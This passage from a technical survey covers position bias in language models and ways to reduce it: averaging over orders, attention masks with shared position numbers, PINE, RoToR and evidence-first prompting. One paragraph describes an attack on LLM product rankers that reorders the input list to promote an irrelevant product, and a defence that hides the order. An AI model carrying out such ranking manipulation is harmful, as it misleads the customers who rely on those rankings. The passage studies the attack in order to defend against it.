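For equally good answers this is exactly one half, so the preference for first place is gone. But the average rises more slowly with quality than σ(γ*x*) does. For answers of nearly equal quality,

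apparent sensitivity ≈ γ · (1 − *D*²)

where *D* is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus that of choosing the second. The reason is that a strongly biased judge often chooses the first answer in both orders. Its two verdicts then cancel to a tie, even if one answer is better.

The example with X and Y fits the formula. A factor of 4 means the model chooses the first of two equal options 80% of the time, so *D* is 0.6 and the formula predicts 64% of the true sensitivity. The plain average of 56% corresponds to log-odds of 0.26, which is 64% of the true 0.41. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, only 36% of the sensitivity would remain. Averaging log-odds avoids the loss when the position preference is constant, but many judges return only a verdict, without the probabilities needed to calculate log-odds.

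To test the formula, Liu, Liu and colleagues used 18 judges and 990 questions. They estimated each judge's place preference on 594 questions, then measured its sensitivity on 198 others with and without a term for that preference. Across 15 judges, the ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed 1 − *D*², and the logarithms of the two quantities had a correlation of 0.99. The other three judges had no usable ratio because their estimated sensitivity was zero in one of the two fits. All three had *D* above 0.9, and no correction can recover much from a judge that nearly always chooses the same place.

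In a direct test, swap-and-average left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its adjusted sensitivity, while the median judge kept 93%. The loss is small for most judges and severe for a few. The loss doesn't reverse the verdict on a single pair, because under this model the better answer still wins on average. It does matter when developers weight or discard judges by their sensitivity, or treat the margin between two models as a measure of quality.

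OSCAR records each verdict with the answer order that produced it. It jointly estimates the models' scores, the judges' sensitivities, and the judges' preferences for position, answer length and their own model family. On four datasets with 65,208 judgements in total, adding the position term alone reduced prediction error on unseen questions by 14 to 23%. On one dataset, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, in agreement with human votes. The baseline ignored order altogether, so this result doesn't show that swap-and-average would have ranked the two models wrongly.

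### Asking again in the same order

Many systems already use self-consistency, in which a model answers the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer is used. This helps on short reasoning problems, where the model tends to make different mistakes on different attempts. But if the order stays fixed, every attempt has the same position bias. If a model has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer in a given order, that answer will get a majority of nine attempts 73% of the time.

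Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested self-consistency on eight models, from 3-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o. They sampled eight answers per prompt without changing the order. They chose the final answer by majority vote on multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o pick the best answer on other tasks. Across seven long-text datasets, performance improved significantly in only 3 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. On summaries, overlap with a reference text fell significantly in 19 of 24 cases, though GPT-4o's ratings of the summaries fell in only 5.

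In a repeat of the lost-in-the-middle experiment with self-consistency, accuracy still followed the U-shaped curve. With 30 passages, Qwen-2.5-7B scored about 15 points lower when the passage containing the answer was in the middle than when it was near the ends. Doubling the number of sampled answers to 16 raised accuracy by less than a point.

The pattern was stronger when the models had to name the passage that held the answer. When that passage came last of 30, all eight attempts were wrong in nearly 60% of cases, so voting among them could not produce the correct answer. Self-consistency lowered accuracy on this task by 20 to 25% for two of the models.

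Position bias may not account for all of these losses. The eight attempts used a fairly high level of randomness, which can make each one worse, while the single answer they were compared with always used the most probable next word. Byerly and Khashabi also attribute the largest drop, 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about research papers, to poor instruction following. They didn't shuffle the passages between attempts, so their results don't measure how much reordering would have helped. Tang, Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence from ranked lists, where more randomness in the wording had almost no effect on quality with 20 shuffles in place, and did harm on one task. Shuffling isn't possible for many of the long texts in the self-consistency tests, such as stories and government reports, because their order carries meaning.

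## Making the model unable to see the order

Averaging can make an answer independent of the order, but the model has to process the prompt again for each order. Another approach removes the order from the calculation, so a single run gives the same answer whatever the order of the items. Its advantage is that this invariance can be proved, whereas a test can cover only a few of the possible orders.

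*Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) shows that hiding the order from a model can prevent manipulation of its rankings. The study tested models that rank 25 products for a customer. An attacker could submit the same list in up to 50 random orders and keep the order that got a chosen product ranked highest. This moved a product with no recorded relevance into the top five in 12% of cases for films and 48% for books. Telling the model to ignore the order, in five different wordings, made no difference in the film test. When the model couldn't see the order, the attack never worked for films or books.

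### The mask and the shared position numbers

The order of the options affects the model's output through causal attention and the position encoding, so the method changes both. The attention mask determines which tokens each token can attend to. The new mask lets each option attend to the question and itself, but not to the other options. All the options start from the same position number. The answer comes after them and can attend to the question and every option.

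Suppose the question is a single token, the options are "black tea" and "iced milk", and one token begins the answer. Position numbers are in brackets, and a tick means the row's token can attend to the column's token.

| | Question | black | tea | iced | milk | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question (1) | ✓ | | | | | |
| black (2) | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| tea (3) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| iced (2) | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
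| milk (3) | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Answer (4) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Under ordinary causal attention, "iced" would have position number 4 and would also read "black" and "tea".

Swapping the two options moves "iced" earlier in the prompt, but it keeps position number 2 and still reads only the question and itself. The other option tokens also keep their position numbers and read the same tokens as before. The answer reads the same four option tokens at the same distances, two places back for "black" and "iced" and one place back for "tea" and "milk". Attention produces a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the first layer's attention gives every token the same output as before the swap. The other operations in a layer treat each token separately, so every token also enters the second layer unchanged, and the same argument applies to each later layer. *Order-Independence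 Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any number of options of any length. Tree attention is the same layout drawn as a tree, with the question as the trunk and each option as a branch that reads only itself and the trunk.

Both changes are needed, because the mask alone would leave the options with different position numbers, and shared numbers alone would still let later options attend to earlier ones. Letting every token attend to every other would remove that difference between earlier and later options, but it would also mix the options up. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives the example of one prompt that calls Paris great and London awful, and another that calls Paris awful and London great. Both contain the same words at the same position numbers, so the model couldn't distinguish them.

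In practice, the mask reduces position bias more than the shared numbers do. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, trained a model to rank 25 films and measured how well its rankings agreed when the list was in different orders, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.54 with shared numbers only, 0.92 with the mask only and 0.99 with both. This fits the theories that trace much of position bias to causal attention.

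Rounding errors and option labels can both break the guarantee. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and these errors build up over the layers. Egressy and Stühmer ran their tests with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones and saw no inconsistent answers, though the extra precision makes the model slower. Letters or numbers in front of the options also reveal their order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues leave these labels out, put each option in quotation marks and choose the one whose text the model gives the highest probability.

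### Using the mask without training

*Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) introduced this layout to fit more worked examples into a prompt. With three separate windows, large models gained about 7 to 9 points on classification tasks with more than six classes.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied the idea to order in Set-Based Prompting. The method requires no training and takes slightly less computation than normal because it skips attention between options. They tested eight models on common-sense questions with five options, in normal and reversed order. For seven of the eight, accuracy with the mask fell between the share of questions the unmodified model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least one. On a broad exam with four options per question, tested in all 24 orders, the Llama 2 models did about as well with the mask as they did without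 it in a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 did only as well as it did without the mask in its worst order.

Passages are harder to handle. With ten passages, McIlroy-Young and colleagues got the best results by splitting the list into a few groups and keeping the normal order within each group, which gives up full invariance to order. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) repeated the lost-in-the-middle experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with longer lists and no retraining. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the positions of the gold passage. PINE and RoToR, both discussed below, let the passages attend to one another.

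| Method | 10 passages | 20 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Parallel Context Windows | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| RoToR, alphabetical order | 61.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| RoToR, order from a ranking model | 61.3 | 61.1 | 60.8 |

Set-Based Prompting scored exactly the same wherever the gold passage was placed, but with 30 passages it was wrong six times out of seven. The method's proof guarantees only that reordering the passages won't change the answer.

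McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lost accuracy: the model does less computation, each option's tokens contain less information because they can't attend to the other options, and the input is unlike anything in the model's training. In an ordinary model's input, no two tokens have the same position number. With 30 passages, the model has to attend to up to 30 tokens at each number when it generates the answer.

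A side benefit of sharing position numbers is that a long prompt uses fewer of them. Llama 2 7B produced garbled text from a 6,018-token article in normal order, but summarised it correctly when the article's sections shared position numbers.

### Training the model to use the mask

If unfamiliar input is the main problem, training on masked prompts should help. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on about 12,000 masked exam questions. Their loss is

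loss = max(0, 1 − (*p* − *n*))

where *p* is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer and *n* is the same figure for the most probable wrong answer. With *p* = −1.2 and *n* = −1.5, the lead is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. Training stops pushing once the lead reaches 1. The usual loss, which only raises the probability of the correct answer, made accuracy worse.

Training with the new loss raised masked accuracy on two question sets outside the training data above the share of questions that the original model got right in at least one of two orders. Training on unmasked questions helped masked accuracy less, so training with the mask matters. But the original model had no extra training, so the result doesn't show that a masked model beats an ordinary one after equal training.

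Egressy and Stühmer made that comparison by training Set-LLM and an ordinary version of each model on the same questions. Set-LLM uses the same separation between options, and also lets tokens within the question or within an option attend in both directions. The table gives percent accuracy for Gemma 2B. The vote is the ordinary model's most common answer across all option orders, or across 24 of the 120 orders for CommonsenseQA.

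| Question set | Options | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst-case | Ordinary, vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| SIQA | 3 | 74.3 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 77.9 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |

Across five models and four question sets, Set-LLM beat the vote in 16 of 20 comparisons while using a single run per question. To reach these scores, both versions in the table were first trained on about 10,000 general instructions, which added 7.3 points to Set-LLM's score on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 to the ordinary model's. With short lists of options, the mask doesn't seem to hurt a trained model. The model still attends to every option when it answers, so it can compare them then.

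Bito and colleagues' ranking model scores each product separately, using only the customer's history and the product's own text. Training compares the products' scores, but the model can't compare products when it ranks a new list. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.817 on films with the mask and 0.849 when trained without it. On books, the scores were 0.387 and 0.411.

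Zhang, Cheng and Chen tested the same design and found larger losses, from 0.829 to 0.784 on films and from 0.618 to 0.510 on books. Averaging an ordinary model over 20 orders gave 0.848 on films. Averaging may therefore be the better choice for ranking when it is practical to run the model many times and a small remaining order effect is acceptable. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the mask and shared numbers to models that also take images, and adds distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's output.

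### Letting the passages read one another

Some questions need the passages to work together. One passage might name a film's director and another give the director's birthplace. Judging two answers to a problem also involves checking one against the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, argue that isolating the passages throws this context away, and propose PINE, which keeps it. PINE requires no training and works as follows:

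1. Let every passage read every other passage, in both directions. Within a passage, tokens still read only themselves and earlier tokens.
2. Give each passage the last place in the list whenever it is the one doing the reading, because the model learned to read only backwards.
3. Measure how important each other passage is to the reader. Compute the attention weights from the reader's tokens to the other passage's tokens without any position encoding, add them up, and divide by the other passage's length.
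4. Number the other passages so that the most important one is nearest the reader.

If B scores higher than C in importance to passage A, the model orders the passages C, B, A when it processes A. For passage B, the order might be A, C, B. Each token after the passages, including each answer token, gets its own order in the same way, and the procedure repeats in every head and layer. None of the steps uses the original order, so the layer-by-layer proof applies again. Without the division in step 3, the method favoured long passages.

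Wang, Zhang and colleagues found PINE especially useful when a model has to pick the better of two answers to a reasoning problem. The table shows percent accuracy for six of the nine models tested. The third column is the average of the first two.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
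| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. That baseline looks too low. A random order puts the better answer first about half the time, so its accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, but for four of these six models it is lower than with either fixed order. Against that average, PINE's mean gain over all nine models falls from about 7 points to about 3.5, and Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing. A 3.5-point gain is still useful from a method that needs no training, and PINE clearly beats isolation on this task, where Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% with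 Parallel Context Windows.

The gains on passages are less consistent. With Llama-3-70B, PINE scored 1.2 points above normal reading with 10 passages and 2.0 points below it with 20. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think the importance scores get worse as the list grows. In their unoptimised code, PINE also took about twice as long as normal reading on pairs and eight times as long with 20 passages.

### Making the shared order simpler

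Yoon and colleagues identify two weaknesses in PINE. First, it gives the model a different passage order for every reader, head and layer, which is far from what the model saw in training. Second, its importance scores are often too close for 16-bit numbers to distinguish. In lists of 30 passages, only 17.3 scores on average were distinct. Tied passages can stay in their original order, which breaks PINE's guarantee that the input order won't affect the output. Even so, Llama's accuracy with PINE varied by only about 1 point as the gold passage moved through those lists.

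RoToR replaces the importance scores with one fixed order, such as alphabetical order. Each passage must still come last when the model processes it, so RoToR treats the list as a circle. If the sorted order is A, B, C, D, E, then the model processes passage C with the list ordered D, E, A, B, C. When the model generates the answer, the order is always A, B, C, D, E. Two passages can tie only if their text is identical. RoToR also takes 23% less time than PINE with 10 passages and 43% less with 30.

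RoToR beat PINE on all three list lengths with Llama. On lists of 50 short facts, Llama answered 52.7% of questions correctly with RoToR, 51.8% with PINE and 49.7% with neither. The results for other models are mixed. With 30 passages in alphabetical order, Qwen1.5-4B averaged 44.7% with RoToR and 47.0% without it. Using a ranking model to set the order raised RoToR's average to 50.6%.

A fixed order makes the answer independent of the input order but, as with sorting options before a single prompt, does not remove the model's preference for certain positions. Yoon and colleagues' comparison lacks an unmodified model given the same sorted list, which would be invariant with almost no extra computation. With alphabetical order, unmodified Llama would probably score near its average of 53%, so RoToR's 59% suggests that two-way reading helps. When a ranking model sets the order, some of the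 benefit may come from the ranking.

### Answering from each passage separately

The simplest way to hide the order is to give the model one passage at a time and combine the results:

combined probability of an answer = (1 / *K*) · Σ P(answer | question, passage *k*)

Each run contains a single passage, so the model has no order to see. The method needs the answers' probabilities, but not access to the mask or the position numbers. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) presents a version called Parallel Ensemble as a simple alternative to the mask, and reports that the mask harms chain-of-thought reasoning. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, however, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a moderate improvement both with and without their mask, on a small part of one exam. Options can likewise be scored one at a time, as Runoff does in its first step. *Prism-1* (2026) also scores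 each option independently of its position and the other options.

A plain average works badly when most passages are irrelevant. Suppose one of 20 passages is gold. With that passage, the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%. With each of the others, it answers from memory, giving 60% to the same wrong answer each time and 10% to the right one. The average is 14% for the right answer and at least 57% for the wrong one. Taking the most confident single answer would fix this case, but then one convincing distractor could decide the result. If the answer requires combining facts from two passages, no single run has enough information.

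The next table compares what the methods cost and the largest lists in their tests.

| Method | Training | Computation per answer | Most items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Based Prompting | None, or about 12,000 questions | Slightly less than normal | 5 options, 30 passages |
| Set-LLM | About 10,000 instructions, then each question set | One run, with 32-bit numbers | 5 options |
| Bito and colleagues' ranking model | 500 training steps | One run | 25 products |
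| PINE | None | 2 times normal for pairs, 8 times for 20 passages | 30 passages, 50 short facts |
| RoToR | None | 43% less time than PINE with 30 passages | 30 passages, 50 short facts |
| Parallel Ensemble | None | One run per group | 3 groups of worked examples |

### Orders that carry meaning

Hiding the order does harm when the order matters. An exam option such as "None of the above" depends on the options before it, and a conversation or a set of instructions makes little sense as an unordered collection. Brown and McIlroy ran into this problem when summarizing company reports. They split 20 consecutive sentences into four groups and masked the groups from one another. The summaries were clearly worse than normal ones, whether or not they had trained the model on exam questions. In their printed example, the masked summaries mention facts from only one of the four groups. The mask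 itself may have caused part of the decline, but the sentences were also meant to be read in order.

The usual reply is that the developer decides where to apply the mask. Set-Based Prompting uses three markers to show where an unordered set begins, where one item is separated from the next, and where the set ends. The rest of the prompt keeps its normal order. Marking sets this way works well for search results, which a program has already split into passages, but it is harder for exams, where someone would have to check each question for options that refer to one another.

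Yoon and colleagues tried to automate the choice between RoToR and the unmodified model. On the same broad exam, RoToR averaged 62.8% over the different orders, against 65.5% for the unmodified Llama. They therefore ran both on each question and took the more confident answer, after adding 0.2 to the unmodified model's confidence. This raised the average to 65.7%, but accuracy again depended on the order. Reversing the options lowered it by 3.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the unmodified model alone.

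## Finding the evidence first, then answering

Unlike hiding the order of the passages, which changes how a model reads them, working in steps changes the task. The model first writes down which passages matter, then answers. This puts its note right beside the answer, however far away the passages are.

Some evidence suggests that models find the relevant passage more easily than they answer questions from it. In *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* (2024), Agrawal, Gao and Gajek gave GPT-4 Turbo documents of 40,000 tokens, divided into short numbered pages, and asked for either the answer to a question or the page that contained it. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the model named the right page 87.6% of the time but answered correctly only 53.6% of the time. On medical abstracts, the figures were 94.8% and 68.4%. Asking for the answer and its page together raised answer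 accuracy to 70.0% on the Wikipedia paragraphs and 82.0% on the medical abstracts.

### Restating the question and naming the passages

The earliest training method of this kind is position-agnostic decomposition, from He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*. They trained a model to write three things in one output:

1. the question again, in full
2. the numbers of the passages that support the answer
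3. the answer itself

He et al. expected attention to fade with distance, so the first two parts put the question and a pointer to the evidence just before the answer.

The training data came from 50,000 Chinese questions with supporting passages. In 70% of the examples, the added distractors were passages that a search engine had rated relevant, and in the rest they were chosen at random. Half of the examples had their passages shuffled so that the gold ones would not always come first. The passage numbers make up only a few tokens of each output and have little effect on the training loss, so another 25,000 examples had only the numbers as their target output. Some examples had no gold passage, and the correct response was to say so.

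In one test, the resulting 13-billion-parameter model had to match a summary to the right passage, which was in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th place. It scored about 99% at every position, while most of the other open models did much worse when the passage was 10th or later.

The steps look less effective in the ablation, in which He and colleagues removed parts of the method. Answers are scored by their overlap with a reference answer, and matching is scored by percent accuracy.

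| Training | Answering from several documents | Matching a summary to its passage |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 44.6 | 98.5 |
| Without restating the question | 38.8 | 98.0 |
| Answer only | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| None of this data | 8.7 | 7.5 |

Training on the new data without any intermediate steps accounts for 29.1 of the 35.9 points gained on answers. Restating the question adds 5.8 points and naming the passages adds 1.0, though no variant removes only the naming step. The answer-only model's matching score fell to 1.3%, but the matching test asks for a passage number, which that model probably wasn't trained to give. When He and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model in the same way, it scored 45.1 on answers and only 50.4% on matching, so good answers evidently didn't depend on reliable naming. Most of the benefit seems to come from retraining on varied positions and difficult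 distractors.

Merely prompting 2023 models to work in steps did not help. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer score barely changed, and its matching accuracy fell from 77.0% to 63.9%. A 34-billion-parameter chat model got better at matching, but its answer score fell from 14.9 to 2.5.

### Reminders and a second prompt

Agrawal and colleagues had more success with two methods that require no training. Instruction repetition inserts a reminder of the task, including the question, every 10,000 tokens. In-context retrieval has the model name up to five relevant pages in one call, then answer in a second call from a new prompt that contains only those pages. They also combined the two methods by putting the reminders into the page-selection prompt.

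The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results on 80,000-token documents, with 50 questions at each of nine positions of the gold page. The position gaps come from the scores Agrawal and colleagues list for each position. They don't list position scores for in-context retrieval alone.

| Method | Google questions, average | Gap | Wikipedia paragraphs, average | Gap | Medical abstracts, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
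| Plain prompt | 48.9 | 38 | 72.0 | 64 | 66.0 | 54 |
| Reminders | 58.0 | 36 | 70.4 | 70 | 77.1 | 30 |
| In-context retrieval | 57.6 | – | 88.7 | – | 89.8 | – |
| Both | 63.8 | 10 | 90.9 | 16 | 95.1 | 6 |

Reminders alone leave a large gap on all three sets. Combining them with in-context retrieval shrinks the gap to 16 points or less. With so few questions per position, chance alone would produce gaps of about 6 or 10 points. Claude-2.1 gained 20 points or more on the Wikipedia and medical questions but only half a point on the Google questions, where many distractors are partly relevant. The reminders add about 1% to the input. In-context retrieval adds a call, but the second prompt is short.

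Agrawal and colleagues think reminders work by shortening the distance between the question and the evidence. To test this, they varied where the reminders appeared in 40,000-token documents. Averaged over four question sets, the plain prompt scored 68.3%. Putting all the reminders at the start of the document gave 68.8%, so repetition alone made little difference. Spreading them out gave 78.5%, and placing a single reminder just before each gold page gave 80.8%.

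Placing reminders every 10,000 tokens somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because on three of the four sets the gold page was always at a multiple of 10,000 tokens, where a reminder also appeared. With a reminder every 20,000 tokens, the average dropped to 76.3%, which still preserved most of the gain.

These are old models, and the newer evidence on repetition concerns shorter prompts. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested giving models the entire prompt twice, which lets every token in the second copy use information from the whole first copy. Without step-by-step reasoning, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, which is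 expected if causal attention is the problem. When the models reasoned step by step, 22 of 28 comparisons showed no significant difference. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of questions.

### Tagging and summarizing in one output

*Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (Park, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) puts all the steps into one prompt and one output. The model marks the relevant sections of a long text, summarizes each one, reasons across the summaries and then answers. For example, it might mark a line near the start where Daniel picks up an apple and a later line where he walks to the kitchen, and conclude that the apple is in the kitchen.

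The tests covered two models and three tasks that hide short facts in 16,000 to 64,000 tokens of unrelated books. Each of the 18 combinations of model, task and length had 25 questions, and was tested with three arrangements of the prompt. All three arrangements beat a plain prompt in 7 of the 18 combinations, and all three lost to it in 3. Those 3 were all on the apple-type task, where the method ought to help because the task requires connecting two facts.

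Each question is worth 4 points in these tests, so most of the differences could be noise. The stated settings limit each output to 20 tokens, which is too few for tags and summaries. If those settings applied throughout, the models can't have carried out the steps. Park and colleagues also didn't report results by the position of the facts, so their study provides little evidence about position bias.

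### Copying out the evidence

More recent work has the model write out the evidence, not just its page number. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ask a model to recite the relevant text, then pose the question in a fresh prompt with only that text. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on grade-school maths problems followed by about 26,000 tokens of essays. GPT-4o gained 2 to 4 points on questions that draw on several documents.

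Their explanation differs from He and colleagues'. Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word from prompts of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than in short prompts. Accuracy also fell when the extra text was only blank space and the evidence came right before the question, where the model had no trouble finding it. Working in steps may therefore help partly because it shortens the prompt, which would improve accuracy wherever the evidence appears.

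A model can't always find all the evidence at the start, since it may need one fact to determine what to look for next. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) found that a model's ability to identify all the relevant passages also depends on which other passages appear with them. *ALR²* (2024), a trained method, collects the evidence once and then reasons over it. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, criticize that design and train models to copy out evidence whenever they need it while reasoning.

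While the model is copying, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact match with the prompt or with the model's earlier output. For example, if the model has copied "was born in", and that phrase occurs once before "Lyon" and once before "Turin", the model can only continue with one of those names or stop copying. Training rewards both the final answer and the choice of evidence. Although the training prompts had at most 10,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens rose from 66.8% to 82.9%.

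Removing the reward for choosing the right evidence lowered the average score across ten kinds of task from 71.3 to 65.5. Removing the exact-match rule lowered it only to 69.4, and raised the score on questions that need several passages, from 62.2 to 70.2. So the choice of evidence matters more than word-for-word copying, except in tasks that require looking up exact strings. The main results are broken down by length and task, but not by the position of the evidence.

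### The bias can move to the selection step

Suppose a prompt has 20 passages and the tenth contains the answer. A developer first asks the model which passages matter, and it names 1, 10 and 17. The developer then puts only those three in a second prompt, so the passage with the answer appears alongside two others instead of 19. If order is still a concern, the developer can average the results over all six orders of the three passages, which is impossible with 20.

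But if the model selects 1, 4 and 17, the second prompt doesn't contain the answer, and reordering can't restore it. The model may then give the same wrong answer in all six orders, so the final step would have a flip rate of zero and appear unbiased.

Let *s*ₖ be the probability that the model selects the gold passage when it is in position *k*. Let *a* be the accuracy of the final answer when the gold passage is on the shortlist, and *b* the accuracy when it isn't and the model must rely on memory. If *a* and *b* don't depend on the original position, then

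accuracy at position *k* = *s*ₖ · *a* + (1 − *s*ₖ) · *b*

position gap = (highest *s* − lowest *s*) · (*a* − *b*)

For example, suppose *a* is 85% and *b* is 25%, and the model selects the gold passage 95% of the time when it is first, 65% when it is tenth and 90% when it is last. Accuracy is then 82%, 64% and 79%. The 18-point gap between first and tenth position comes entirely from the selection step.

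Even when a shortlist includes the gold passage, position bias can still affect the answer if the passages disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that models given contradictory evidence rely too much on whichever piece comes first.

When a method keeps everything in one output, the original positions of the passages can still affect the answer. But a bad selection does less damage, because the passages the model failed to name remain in its context. This may be why He and colleagues' model did well despite poor selections. Human annotators checked 140 of its outputs and found that it had named 70.9% of the supporting passages, and that only 43.0% of the passages it named were correct.

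Some models show position bias when selecting evidence. In *GOLD PANNING*, Byerly and Khashabi (2025) had models cite the relevant passage among 100. For each position, they compared how often a model cited a relevant passage with how often it cited an irrelevant one. Gemma-3-12B distinguished the two well at both ends of the list but much less well in the middle, while the larger Gemma-3-27B did almost equally well at every position. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still neglected most of a long list of materials, choosing almost none to test from beyond the first 100 places.

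The ablations fit the idea that some of the bias moves to the page-selection step. In Agrawal and colleagues' combined method, the reminders appear only in the page-selection prompt. Adding them still raised GPT-4 Turbo's final accuracy by 2 to 6 points on the four question sets, so selection without reminders must have been missing useful pages. On the Wikipedia questions, the combined method's accuracy still dipped to 78% when the gold page was 10,000 tokens into the document, compared with 86 to 94% elsewhere. The plain prompt also did worst there, at 26%. The remaining dip is only a few questions out of 50, but its location suggests that selection has a much weaker form of the same bias.

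He and colleagues' model scored 99% wherever the correct passage appeared, which suggests that training can remove position bias from passage selection, at least when there are 20 passages and the summary is easy to match to the right one. When annotators checked the model on real questions, they found that it missed 29% of the supporting passages, but He and colleagues didn't report whether it missed more of those in the middle of the input.

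Some newer models may have little position bias when finding simple facts. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash could find a single fact wherever it appeared in a document that nearly filled its prompt limit.

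## Does longer reasoning remove the bias?

The search-then-answer methods specify what a model writes before it answers, but many current models reason at length without such instructions. If that reasoning alone made their answers independent of order, developers would have little use for most of the other remedies. Li and colleagues conclude that it nearly eliminates the effect of order. However, Wang (2026) reports in *More Thinking, More Bias* that, within a single model, longer reasoning is associated with stronger position bias.

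Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who introduced PriDe in 2023, found that chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before its answer) did not meaningfully reduce the bias on multiple-choice questions, according to *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026). Models have become much better at reasoning since that early result.

### Exam questions, with and without reasoning

Li and colleagues tested eight models, ranging in size from Qwen3-1.7B to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used about 14,000 English exam questions in 57 subjects and asked each question four times, placing the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn. The models answered either directly or after the sentence "Let's think step by step". They then repeated both tests with five worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the position gaps in points.

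| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, with examples | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

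Without examples, the added sentence cut the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. Six of the eight models improved, but GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. With so many questions, an unbiased model that is right 80% of the time would have an expected gap of at most 0.7 points, so the remaining gaps of 3 to 5 points reflect bias rather than chance. Li and colleagues describe the bias as consistently low when the examples include reasoning, but GPT-5.2's gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points in that test.

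They also conclude that larger models have less bias. With reasoning and no examples, the gap shrinks fairly steadily with size among the Qwen models. Without reasoning, the pattern is much weaker, since Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B in both tests.

The gaps are often larger in other languages. The next table gives them for the step-by-step prompt without examples. The English column repeats the figures from the full set of questions, while each other language was tested on a sample of 1,425.

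| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 27.5 | 18.5 |
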